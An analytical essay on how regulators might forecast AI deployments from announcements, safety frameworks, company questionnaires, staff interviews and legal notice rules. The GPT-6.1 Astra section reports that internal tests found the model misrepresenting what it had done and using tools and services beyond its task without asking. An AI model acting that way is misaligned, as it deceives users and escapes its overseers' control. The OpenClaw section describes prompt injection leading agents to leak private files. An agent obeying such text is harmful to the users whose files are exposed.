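Survey writers can't ask about a specific product that doesn't exist yet, however well they word their questions. Before November 2025, for example, they could not have asked about OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Depending on its permissions, it can read email, open files and run commands. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version that month under the name Clawdbot. After Anthropic objected to the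 resemblance to "Claude", he renamed it Moltbot and, within days, OpenClaw.

OpenClaw spread within weeks. By the end of January 2026, more than 100,000 people had bookmarked the project on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Bookmarking a project doesn't mean using it, but Stack Overflow's April survey also found substantial use. In the article's text, the share that had used OpenClaw for work is 17% and the share that wanted to is 32%, but the article's chart shows 19% and 45%. In the chart, more people wanted to use OpenClaw than any other agent framework, including ones that had been available for years.

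Security problems followed almost at once. In early February, researchers found hundreds of malicious add-ons in a public directory for OpenClaw, including some that stole passwords. Some users had also set up the agent so that strangers could reach it over the internet. Such agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. An agent that can open private files and send messages may then leak those files.

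This deployment was high-risk by most measures. It had broad permissions, many users and weak safeguards, and people often left it running unattended.

No survey of companies' plans in mid-2025 could have named OpenClaw, because it did not exist yet. The 2025 developer survey listed 19 tools for building and coordinating agents, and respondents could only report on tools that existed. Surveying large companies would have been especially unhelpful. In the second quarter of 2025, 46% of the leaders KPMG surveyed planned only to buy ready-made agents, and 51% planned to combine bought agents with their own (KPMG, 2025). At the end of the year, 72% planned to get agents from trusted technology providers. Such plans did not cover a free program by a single developer, which an employee could install without telling the people who answered the survey.

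The developers who later installed OpenClaw couldn't have planned to use it, but many probably had a view on whether they would let an AI agent read their messages and run commands on their computers. Researchers could have surveyed them about that in 2025 without knowing what the product would be called.

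## AI companies' announced releases and safety promises

AI companies know about their next models long before outsiders could name them in a questionnaire, and they often discuss these models publicly. Their announcements are free to collect, so a regulator might reasonably start with them, although a company may benefit from making an inaccurate announcement.

Companies may use announcements to deter rivals. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* analyses a firm that wants to announce a planned product to build demand, but knows that competitors will hear the announcement too. If a competitor might develop the same product, the firm may announce untruthfully to discourage it. Announcements can also help keep customers, because a business that expects a better model next month may delay signing a contract with another company. They also reach investors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety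 standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected share offerings while disagreeing in public about whether they needed to slow down for safety. A company that promises to be careful may also persuade regulators that they don't need a new law.

A company may want customers to expect a powerful model within weeks, and regulators to believe that it will wait as long as safety requires. These aims conflict, and because everyone hears the same public statement, the company can't exaggerate freely in either direction. Companies answering a confidential survey don't face this check, though they also have less to gain from exaggerating.

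### What a costless statement can reveal

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it, and the listener can't check it at the time. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied how much a listener can learn from cheap talk and found that the speaker will, in effect, report only a range that contains the truth.

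Suppose an AI company plans to release a new model sometime in the next ten months. The company knows when the model will be ready, but a business customer knows only that it could be any time in that period. The customer wants to leave its current supplier in the month when the model is ready. The AI company wants the customer to leave one month earlier, so that the old supplier has no chance to win the customer back. Each side's loss is the square of the number of months between the date the customer leaves and the date that side prefers.

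If the customer believed exact dates, the AI company would always name a date one month too early. The customer would learn to add a month, the company would subtract another, and exact dates would soon be useless to the customer.

A vaguer statement can still be credible. Suppose the company says only that the model will be ready "within seven months" or "later than that". A customer who believes it will plan for the middle of the range, which is 3.5 months in the first case and 8.5 in the second. If the model will take exactly seven months, the company wants the customer to leave at six, so the two statements suit it equally well because 3.5 and 8.5 are equally far from six. The company prefers the first statement if the model will be ready sooner and the second if it will take longer, so it never gains by lying.

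How precise the statement can be depends on how far apart the two sides' wishes are. If the date can fall anywhere in a period of *T* months and the AI company wants the customer to leave *b* months early, then up to *N* different ranges can be believable as long as

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < *T*.

With *T* at 10 and *b* at 1, at most two ranges are possible. If the company wanted a six-day head start (*b* = 0.2), five would be possible. If it wanted two and a half months or more, the customer should ignore whatever it says. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the speaker can reveal everything if speaker and listener want the same outcome, but talk conveys nothing useful if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

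A regulator's position lies between these extremes. An AI company and a regulator both want to avoid a disaster, but the company usually wants to release sooner. By this reasoning, the regulator can expect to learn whether a release is weeks or many months away, but should not rely on the exact date.

Companies that mislead people with their announcements may not be believed next time. According to *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2010), this concern for reputation allows announcements to convey part of the truth about a product's quality. Investors also seem to distinguish between announcements. *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals* (Prasad Mishra and Bhabra, 2001) found that share prices rose on announcements that came with evidence and were hard to reverse, but did not react to those that were easy to take back. For an AI model, such evidence might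 be published test results or a delivery date in a customer's contract.

### Software that arrived late

Software companies were announcing products too early long before the current AI boom. Products that arrive very late or never are called vaporware. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) studied 123 important software products that companies had announced before introducing them between 1985 and 1995, and found that 47% were more than three months late. The sample seems to include only products that eventually came out, so the share of all announced products that were this late or never released was probably higher.

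A firm may miss an announced release date because it never meant to meet it or because it ran into bugs, so a delay alone doesn't show that the firm was bluffing. Telling the two apart requires evidence about motive. If firms are bluffing, delays should be more common where an early announcement could keep a rival out of the market. If they are planning badly, delays should depend on how difficult the software is, regardless of whether there is a rival to deter.

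Missing an announced release date can be expensive, which is some reason to think that many companies that miss their dates meant to keep them. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 firms that missed deadlines for introducing products, and found that announcing the delay cut their market value by 5.25% on average. Once AI companies sell shares to the public, the same penalty could make their dates more reliable, but it could also lead them to stop giving dates.

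### Fifteen announcements by AI companies

The next table scores 15 public statements about AI models and features from 2025 and 2026. Eight come from chief executives' posts on X, and the rest from company posts and statements, a livestream and an investor call. The sample isn't random. It favours prominent products and statements that gave some idea of timing, and it probably contains too many famous delays. Eight of the 15 statements are OpenAI's.

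"On time" means the product came out within the stated period, counting "weeks" as up to two months and "months" as up to six. "Late" means it missed that period, whether or not it has come out since. "Dropped" means the company shelved or skipped it.

| Stated | Company and product | Promised for | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-4.5 | within weeks | 27 February 2025 | On time |
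| Apr 2025 | OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | a couple of weeks later | 16 April 2025 | On time |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | a few months later | 7 August 2025 | On time |
| Apr 2025 | Meta, Llama 4 Behemoth | no public date | Meta moved on to other models | No date |
| Apr 2025 | xAI, Grok 3.5 | the next week | xAI skipped to Grok 4 | Dropped |
| May 2025 | Google, full release of Gemini 2.5 Flash | early June | 17 June 2025 | Late |
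| Jun 2025 | xAI, Grok 4 | just after 4 July | 9 July 2025 | On time |
| Jul 2025 | OpenAI, open-weight model | the next week | 5 August 2025 | Late |
| Aug 2025 | Anthropic, much better Claude models | the coming weeks | 29 September 2025 | On time |
| Aug 2025 | xAI, Grok 5 | the end of 2025 | did not appear in 2025 | Late |
| Oct 2025 | OpenAI, erotica for verified adults | December 2025 | postponed, then shelved in March 2026 | Dropped |
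| Oct 2025 | OpenAI, an automated AI research "intern" | September 2026 | no agreed test of success | Not scored |
| Jan 2026 | OpenAI, trial of advertisements in ChatGPT | the coming weeks | 9 February 2026 | On time |
| Jan 2026 | Meta, first models from its new AI lab | the coming months | April 2026 | On time |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | "eventually" | 3 September 2026 | No date |

Of the 12 statements that can be scored, seven were fulfilled on time, three late and none early. The other two were about products that the company dropped.

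The record looks much worse without the vague promises. Five of the seven successes were for periods such as "weeks" or "the coming months", which are hard to miss. Only two of the seven more precise statements came true (o3 with o4-mini, and Grok 4). A no-change forecast, that the product would not be out on time, would have been right for the other five, and so beats the companies' own dates. The sample is tiny, but the results fit the theory of cheap talk, in which companies can credibly announce a rough range but not an exact date.

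One of the three late scores is debatable. In June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said only that the open-weight model would come later in the summer, and it did, so scoring it against that statement would make it a success. The choice of statement matters because companies often restate a date several times, and a generous scorer can nearly always find a version that came true.

Release dates are an incomplete measure, as the two promises without a date show. Meta never released Behemoth, but when it previewed the model, it said it was already using Behemoth to train smaller ones, which is an internal deployment.

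OpenAI's research "intern" would also be an internal deployment. Altman said in October 2025 that the company was aiming for a system able to do an intern's work on AI research by September 2026, and warned that it might miss that target. This is probably the most important statement in the table for early warning, since it concerns AI that helps build more AI. But the target does not specify which tasks the system must complete, how reliably, or with how much help.

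Companies also release some models without publicly giving a date beforehand. In 2025 these included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, V3.1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Calculating the share of releases that announcements predicted would require a full list of releases, which the table can't provide because it starts from announcements.

### Delays for safety

OpenAI gave safety as its reason for delaying the open-weight model, a model whose weights (the numbers that determine how it works) anyone can download for free. AiNews reported that Altman postponed the release indefinitely on the Friday before the planned launch week, to run more safety tests. The explanation is believable because, as Altman said in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*, a company can't take weights back once it has released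 them. But AiNews also noted that Moonshot AI, a Chinese rival, had just released a powerful open model, so OpenAI may have wanted time to improve its own. An outsider can't tell how much each reason mattered. The delay was announced as indefinite but lasted less than four weeks.

The delay of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 gave a more useful warning. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It gave no release date but said it would release the model eventually, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

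OpenAI released Astra 27 days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the critical level, meaning that, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. People who defend computer networks therefore had almost four weeks' notice of a risky deployment. The earlier statement helped them because it described what the model might be able to do, even though it gave no date.

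OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, described new safeguards and a slower approach to training, which news reports called a pause. Readers could easily have expected more time before the release of Astra, which followed 16 days later. OpenAI later explained that it had paused certain training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and had held back some larger training runs for longer. Those larger runs were for future versions of Astra, so pausing them did not have to delay the version that was nearly finished.

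### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was scrapping the release because of concerns researchers raised during internal testing. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) adds that the model had been due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

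*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that tests found the model didn't follow instructions closely enough, misled users about what it had and hadn't done, and used outside tools and services beyond its assigned task without asking. The model was also expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, which would have made each of these faults more dangerous.

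Suppose a survey in early September had asked OpenAI how likely it was to release the model by the end of October, and OpenAI had honestly answered 90%. A warning based on that answer would have been a false alarm. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Under this rule, OpenAI's answer would get a penalty of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for an answer of 50%.

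Yet OpenAI did what a regulator would want when it tested the model, found that it was unsafe and changed its plan. In a survey that rewarded companies for accurate forecasts, OpenAI would have scored better by going ahead than by cancelling. The single miss isn't evidence that OpenAI was overconfident, since one in ten events with a 90% probability should fail to happen.

The score also depends on which event the warning was about. It would have been false as a warning of a public release, but correct as a warning that OpenAI had a more autonomous model that sometimes deceived its users. Shelving a release doesn't by itself stop a company's own staff from using the model.

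The public got no warning, because outsiders learned of the planned release and its cancellation on the same day. OpenAI had apparently not announced the model, and Gangwar thought it might have done so at a developer conference on 29 September if the release had gone ahead. Only someone who could ask OpenAI in confidence could have received this false alarm, or the useful information that came with it.

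The known facts mostly count against the suspicion that OpenAI used safety as an excuse for a disappointing product, or as good publicity before selling shares. The company gave up a launch that was days or weeks away, and its explanation was that the product deceives people, which few firms would choose to advertise. However, the account of the tests comes from OpenAI itself.

### Promises about when not to deploy

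AI companies have also publicly promised to hold back deployments under certain conditions. If those promises are reliable, a forecaster can rule out deployments that would break them.

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company on what it had disclosed about keeping them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments or report progress to the public, and much of what the companies did is unclear from public information. A low score can therefore mean that a company did little or that it disclosed little. The commitments were also often worded too vaguely to establish what a company had to do.

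The commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 are closer to a deployment plan. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises them. Twenty companies agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy the model at all "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". They also agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how they would do this.

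Publishing a safety framework is the easiest of these promises to keep and to check. By November 2025, eight of the 20 companies had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories. Twelve companies had published a framework by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), and the number was still 12 at the end of the year. Because 40% of signatories failed to publish a framework, a forecaster shouldn't assume that every signatory would give up a profitable release.

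The existing frameworks are hard to use for forecasting. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The scores were low, though they acknowledge that this may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. They also found the commitments so vague that it is difficult to predict a company's decisions or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. *Third-party compliance reviews* similarly reports that outsiders often can't tell whether companies follow their own frameworks. At the time, only Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, had promised to commission outside reviews.

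Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion, a model's power to change people's beliefs, as a core risk in its framework. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now handle it through its usage rules or as a wider question for society. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution called the change an example of the industry's "hubris". A forecaster who had relied on the old framework to rule out the release of a highly persuasive model would have had to redo the forecast.

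### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The most debated change of this kind is Anthropic's. In September 2023, the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from an AI company. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards. If those safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop. PC Gamer quotes the original policy's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

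Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise. It divides the old commitments into measures Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do and stronger measures it recommends to the whole industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the new version didn't weaken any existing safeguards. The change affects what Anthropic will do about more capable future models, which is what a forecaster cares about.

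Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons. Its researchers found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Governments had also done less about AI safety than Anthropic had hoped. One company alone may be unable to provide some of the safeguards that the old policy implied for later models. As an example, Anthropic cites a report in which RAND judged security against the most capable governments' hackers to be "currently not possible".

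Anthropic also argues that pausing alone could make things worse, because less careful companies would take the lead. Williams and Freund add that the old policy, though meant to prevent dangerous deployments, gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

Critics think Anthropic gave up too much. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will now rely on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He also says it had previously changed some requirements when they were inconvenient. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They are still fairly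 positive about the change, because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and they prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow.

Their strongest evidence for that view is a footnote. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened this exception considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, the same threshold without equivalent protection. Since competitors' models are often about as capable as Anthropic's, that condition could easily have been met. On paper, the promise to pause had depended on other companies for more than a year before Anthropic dropped it.

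The new version of Anthropic's policy also changes one of the triggers. The old version required a detailed safety argument once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Judging by its name, OpenAI's research "intern" would come close to the old threshold but could fall far short of the new one. If Anthropic built a similar system, its current policy might require much less of it than the old policy would have.

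In exchange, Anthropic now publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. The reports include models used only inside the company if Anthropic judges that these models add significant risks beyond those of its public ones. This could give better early warning than the old promise, because it provides regular information about internal deployment. But Anthropic decides which internal models qualify, outside experts review the reports only in certain circumstances, and a model could be in use for months before a report covers it.

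### Insincere, or overtaken by events?

Whether Anthropic misled people is a separate question from whether the new policy is better. A promise is insincere if the company doesn't expect to keep it when making it, and the public evidence doesn't show that this was the case. Anthropic built the safeguards the policy required against biological and chemical weapons and put them into use in May 2025, which it probably wouldn't have done if the policy had been for show. It also announced the change publicly and explained its reasons, knowing that people would trust it less.

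What Anthropic let others believe is harder to defend. Many people took the promise to pause as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. The escape clause was public, but it was in a footnote. Anthropic also benefited from the stronger reading, because one stated aim of the policy was to encourage competitors to adopt similar rules, and a firm promise was more likely to do that than one with a large exception. Anthropic may well have been sincere about trying to meet its conditions and still have let people overestimate how firmly it was bound.

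A sincere promise can fail as a forecast just as an insincere one can. Anthropic says it changed the policy before its models reached the levels where the hardest requirements would apply. Changing the policy is better than breaking it, but it means nobody could test whether the company would keep its original promise. Armstrong's fourth condition, that new information is unlikely to change the plan, is very hard to meet for a promise about models several generations away.

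Whether a company honestly changed its plans or bluffed matters more for the next forecast. If companies run late because software is difficult, past delays are a reasonable guide to future ones, and a forecaster can add a few weeks to each announced date. But deliberate misstatements vary with the audience and the stakes, so a correction based on last year's announcements may fail when a company has the most to gain.

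The version history of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a rough idea of how long such promises last. It lists four revisions between September 2023 and February 2026, or about one every seven months, though some were minor. Anyone who uses the policy to predict what Anthropic will do in a year's time should expect at least one more revision before then.

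## Questionnaires and interviews inside AI companies

Outsiders can question AI companies directly as well as read what they choose to announce. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, has sent companies a questionnaire four times since 2024 for an index that grades their safety practices. Companies filled it in half the time, and almost none of its questions are about what they will deploy next. Company staff may know more about upcoming deployments, but they also have more to lose by answering.

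### What the questionnaire covers

The first questionnaire, in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), had 85 questions, on subjects including office security cameras and human extinction. The questionnaires in later editions have 34. In the latest edition, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), 16 questions are about whistleblowing, six about outside testing before release, nine about other safety practices and only three about internal deployment.

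OpenAI reported that outside testers finished testing its model only after the company had deployed it broadly among its own staff. Another company said its outside tests came first. A government that relies on outside testers for early warning would therefore learn about some models only after many employees had started using them.

None of the questions asks which model a company will deploy next, when, or with what permissions. A few are about the future. The 2024 edition asked what probability of a global catastrophe a company would accept before pausing development, and neither of the two companies that filled in the questionnaire answered that question. The 2026 edition asks companies that haven't fully carried out their safety frameworks when they expect to do so.

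Adding a question about the next deployment probably wouldn't help much, because the institute publishes all responses in full and tells companies to leave out anything confidential. Companies would have the same reasons to slant their answers as they have to slant any public announcement.

Companies don't always separate plans from practice. In mid-2025, one company ticked the box saying it had commissioned outside testing before release, but explained that it intended to share its model with testers.

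### Three plans from xAI

In 2024, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, volunteered several plans in its answers, and later editions show what became of three of them.

xAI said it would write whistleblower protections "soon". By June 2025 it had a policy, though not a public one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). It also said that a forthcoming safety framework would specify how much risk it would tolerate. xAI did publish a framework, but in 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to decisions about deployment. Finally, xAI said it was starting interviews for a safety team. In 2026 the institute found no evidence of a meaningful one.

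The company kept one plan, kept another mainly on paper and apparently did not keep the third. This pattern is plausible, since a few people can write a policy in weeks, while a team needs money and attention for years. But three plans from one company are far too few to estimate how often companies carry out their plans, and none of the three was a plan to deploy anything.

### Who replied

| Edition | Filled in the questionnaire | Did not |
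|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | xAI, Zhipu | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| December 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Meta |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI |

Only Zhipu, a Chinese company that now calls itself Z.ai, replied every time. DeepSeek has never replied.

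The grades don't consistently support the idea that companies skip the questionnaire because they have something to hide. In 2024, the companies that filled it in averaged 0.93 on a scale that goes up to 4.3, while the others averaged 1.41. Anthropic came first in both 2024 and July 2025 without filling it in. By July 2026 the relationship had reversed, with companies that replied averaging 1.83 and those that didn't averaging 0.58.

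Part of the 2026 gap comes from the index's design, because the graders read the answers and replying is one of the 37 things the index covers. But the direct penalty for not replying has been too small to give companies much reason to answer 85 questions. In 2024 the institute lowered a company's mark by one grade step in one of six categories if it didn't reply. If the categories count equally, that lowers the overall score by about 0.05.

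Companies can have harmless reasons for not replying. In 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sent long lists of documents they had already published. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave companies less than three weeks to respond. The institute also acknowledges that self-governance and information-sharing are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, so DeepSeek's silence means less than an American company's would.

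A company may also object to who is asking. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) tracks, among other things, whether companies have endorsed the institute's own statement, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company trying to build superintelligence might not want to help an organisation that campaigns against it.

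The same company may answer one organisation and not another. Anthropic and xAI both replied to the institute in autumn 2025, but neither prepared a report that year for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores companies on what they disclose, so Stanford's researchers collected the information themselves. The share of companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. However, seven of the nine companies that Stanford scored in both years still prepared a report in 2025, so much of the fall probably occurred because Stanford contacted a different set of companies.

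### How much silence can tell

A company's silence can still be weak evidence that it is planning a risky deployment. Suppose that 30% of companies are planning one, and that 60% of those ignore a questionnaire, compared with 40% of the rest. The probability that a silent company is planning one is then 39%, up from 30%. That might justify a follow-up call, but not an accusation.

A regulator can learn more from a change in whether a company replies to the questionnaire than from steady silence. xAI stopped replying in 2026 after three editions, and its rank fell from fourth to seventh. Meta replied for the first time and rose from sixth to fourth. Both changes may reflect a new attitude to safety, but a company might also stop replying because the person who filled in the form has left.

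A refusal to answer a specific question can reveal more than an unanswered email, because somebody has evidently read the question. In 2024, Zhipu wrote "Not convenient to disclose" in reply to eight questions, including whether its board could veto large deployments and whether it had set a level of risk above which it wouldn't release a model's weights. The withheld answers would be more useful to a forecaster than most of the ones Zhipu gave. The refusals could be due to commercial secrecy as easily as to anything more worrying.

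Missing replies, like yes-or-no answers, limit what the totals can show. If all five companies that replied in 2026 had denied planning a certain deployment, as many as four of the nine could still have been planning it. The four that did not reply also had the lowest grades, so their answers would have been the most useful for early warning.

### Asking staff anonymously

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company employees who want to raise concerns, surveys staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. The main questionnaire takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. The survey covers what concerns people could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and where staff can report them. AIWI developed it with Coventry University and plans to publish a report on the findings, but won't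 rank the companies.

If AIWI asked for proof of employment, respondents would no longer be anonymous. It therefore relies on indirect checks:

- It recruits people in ways that give a first indication of where they work.
- It asks about trivial details that only someone inside these companies would know.
- It watches for inconsistent patterns in how people move through the questionnaire.
- It removes entries with conflicting answers afterwards.

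These checks should keep out most pranksters. They are weaker against former employees or a company's communications staff, who could also know the trivia. They also seem to conflict with AIWI's promise of "no metadata collection", because AIWI says elsewhere that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This may mean only timings and page order, but a nervous employee can't verify that.

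Every question is optional, including which company the respondent works for. This protects respondents, but some answers can't serve as a warning about any particular company. The sample will probably also overrepresent people with concerns, since they have more reason to take part in a whistleblowing organisation's survey.

### Regular government interviews

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a US government agency regularly interview employees of the leading AI companies. It suggests the AI Safety Institute, which tests models, or CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency.

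To show why regular interviews are needed, they imagine a company whose new model makes its AI research ten times faster. Fearing a less careful competitor, the company lets the model take over much of that research, even though it isn't sure its safeguards are good enough. Some employees see the danger but don't know whom in government to contact, or when anyone would take them seriously. If the government held regular interviews, it would contact them.

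Routine interviews also give some cover to people who speak up. An employee who is known to have called a government hotline, which Wasil and colleagues also recommend, would come under suspicion, but being one of 50 employees the government interviews every quarter would not be suspicious.

Wasil and colleagues cite similar interviews in nuclear security and aviation as precedents. They also suggest placing auditors inside AI companies, modelled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. These precedents suggest that governments can question staff regularly in industries with serious secrets, but they offer less support for using the answers to forecast deployments. A nuclear inspector can compare what staff say with written rules and the plant itself, but an interviewer who asks about next quarter's deployments hears about decisions that managers can still change.

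Random interviews could also miss a plan that few people know about. If 20 of a company's 1,000 employees know of a planned deployment, an interviewer who picks five people at random has about a 10% chance of reaching at least one of them. With 50 interviews, the chance is about 64%. Choosing people by job, such as those who grant AI agents access to the company's servers, would be more efficient.

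Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, also suggest interviewing or surveying technical staff. They observed that the American and British government institutes tested models only before public release and had no way to track the models companies were using for their own research. They think developers are unlikely to be surprised by increasing automation of AI development. If they are right, a government could learn about this automation from interviews well before it could from any product.

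Clymer and colleagues cite Owen's 2024 interviews with AI researchers for Epoch AI, a research organisation, to show what staff could report. Researchers can describe how helpful AI agents have become in their own work, which is a reasonable way to track automation. But their forecasts of what AI will be able to do are not the same as a company's plans. A researcher could correctly expect that agents will soon be able to run experiments alone without knowing whether managers will allow it.

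None of these surveys or interviews provides a hit rate or false-alarm rate for AI companies' private deployment plans, because none has compared those plans with what the companies later deployed. The Future of Life Institute doesn't collect such plans, AIWI doesn't list them among its topics, and the government interviews have only been proposed. The nearest substitute is xAI's three plans from 2024.

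### Executives or staff

Executives know the planned release date and can change it. Staff are more likely to know what a model did in last week's tests and how colleagues are already using it. For example, before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over problems in internal tests, an executive could have given the planned month of release, while a researcher could have described the test results. A forecaster would want both answers, and disagreement between them would be a useful warning that the plan might change.

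The person who writes a company's official reply may not make its decisions. In 2024, when the Future of Life Institute asked about an internal audit team, the person answering for xAI wrote, "I, Dan, look around and go to various random meetings". Asked whether any internal body reviewed deployment decisions, the same person replied, "Not E's style", where "E" is presumably Musk. The respondent was candid but could hardly promise what Musk would do next. Larger companies can circulate the questionnaire among colleagues, which probably makes the answers more accurate but less candid.

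Confidentiality agreements may also limit what staff can tell researchers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures but made exceptions for disclosures inside the company and to regulators. By that description, an employee could tell a regulator about a deployment plan but might breach a contract by telling a university researcher.

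Even answers given to a government interviewer might not always be protected. OpenAI's whistleblowing policy specifically protects disclosures to agencies "charged with the enforcement of any laws or regulations", and an institute that only tests models may not count as one. Whistleblower protections are also meant for people reporting danger or wrongdoing, but an employee who answers a question about next month's plans may be reporting neither.

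Staff may keep quiet even when a written policy protects them, if they have seen their employer enforce a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticising the company. In 2026 the institute gave Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable marks for quality but criticised the company for actively enforcing such an agreement.

Anonymity is hard to protect when few people know a plan. Suppose 30 employees know when an AI agent will get access to live servers. If a survey reports answers by three types of job and two levels of seniority, each group contains only five of them on average. Encryption doesn't solve this, because the answer shows that the respondent was one of the 30. A suspicious company could also give different employees slightly different dates and see which one leaks.

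The survey's organisers could protect respondents by publishing only combined results for all the companies. But if a government learns only that someone at one of six companies expects a risky deployment next month, it won't know which company to contact.

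## Advance notice required by law

Governments can also make companies report their plans. Since 1989, larger American employers have had to give notice of mass layoffs, and economists have compared tens of thousands of these notices with what followed. AI developers now have reporting duties too, but most of these concern models they have already built and may already be using.

### Sixty days' notice of layoffs

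The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' written notice before closing a site where 50 or more full-time workers will lose their jobs. They must also give notice before laying off 500 or more workers at one site, or 50 to 499 if that is at least a third of the workforce. The notice goes to workers, the state and the local government, and gives the address, the expected date of the first job loss and the number of workers affected.

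For *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss* (2022), Krolikowski and Lunsford collected about 75,000 notices from 33 states, covering more than 8 million workers. When the number of workers under notice in a state rose by 1,000, new claims for unemployment benefit rose by about 270 the next month. Over the next two months, private employment grew by about 2,100 fewer jobs than it otherwise would have. That is more jobs than the notices covered, so the notices are probably also a sign of wider trouble, including layoffs at firms too small to report.

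In the 2008–09 recession, the number of workers under notice jumped in October 2008, two months before layoffs did in the government's monthly employer survey and three months before benefit claims from mass layoffs did. The notices also gave an early sign of improvement, peaking in December while mass-layoff claims kept rising until May.

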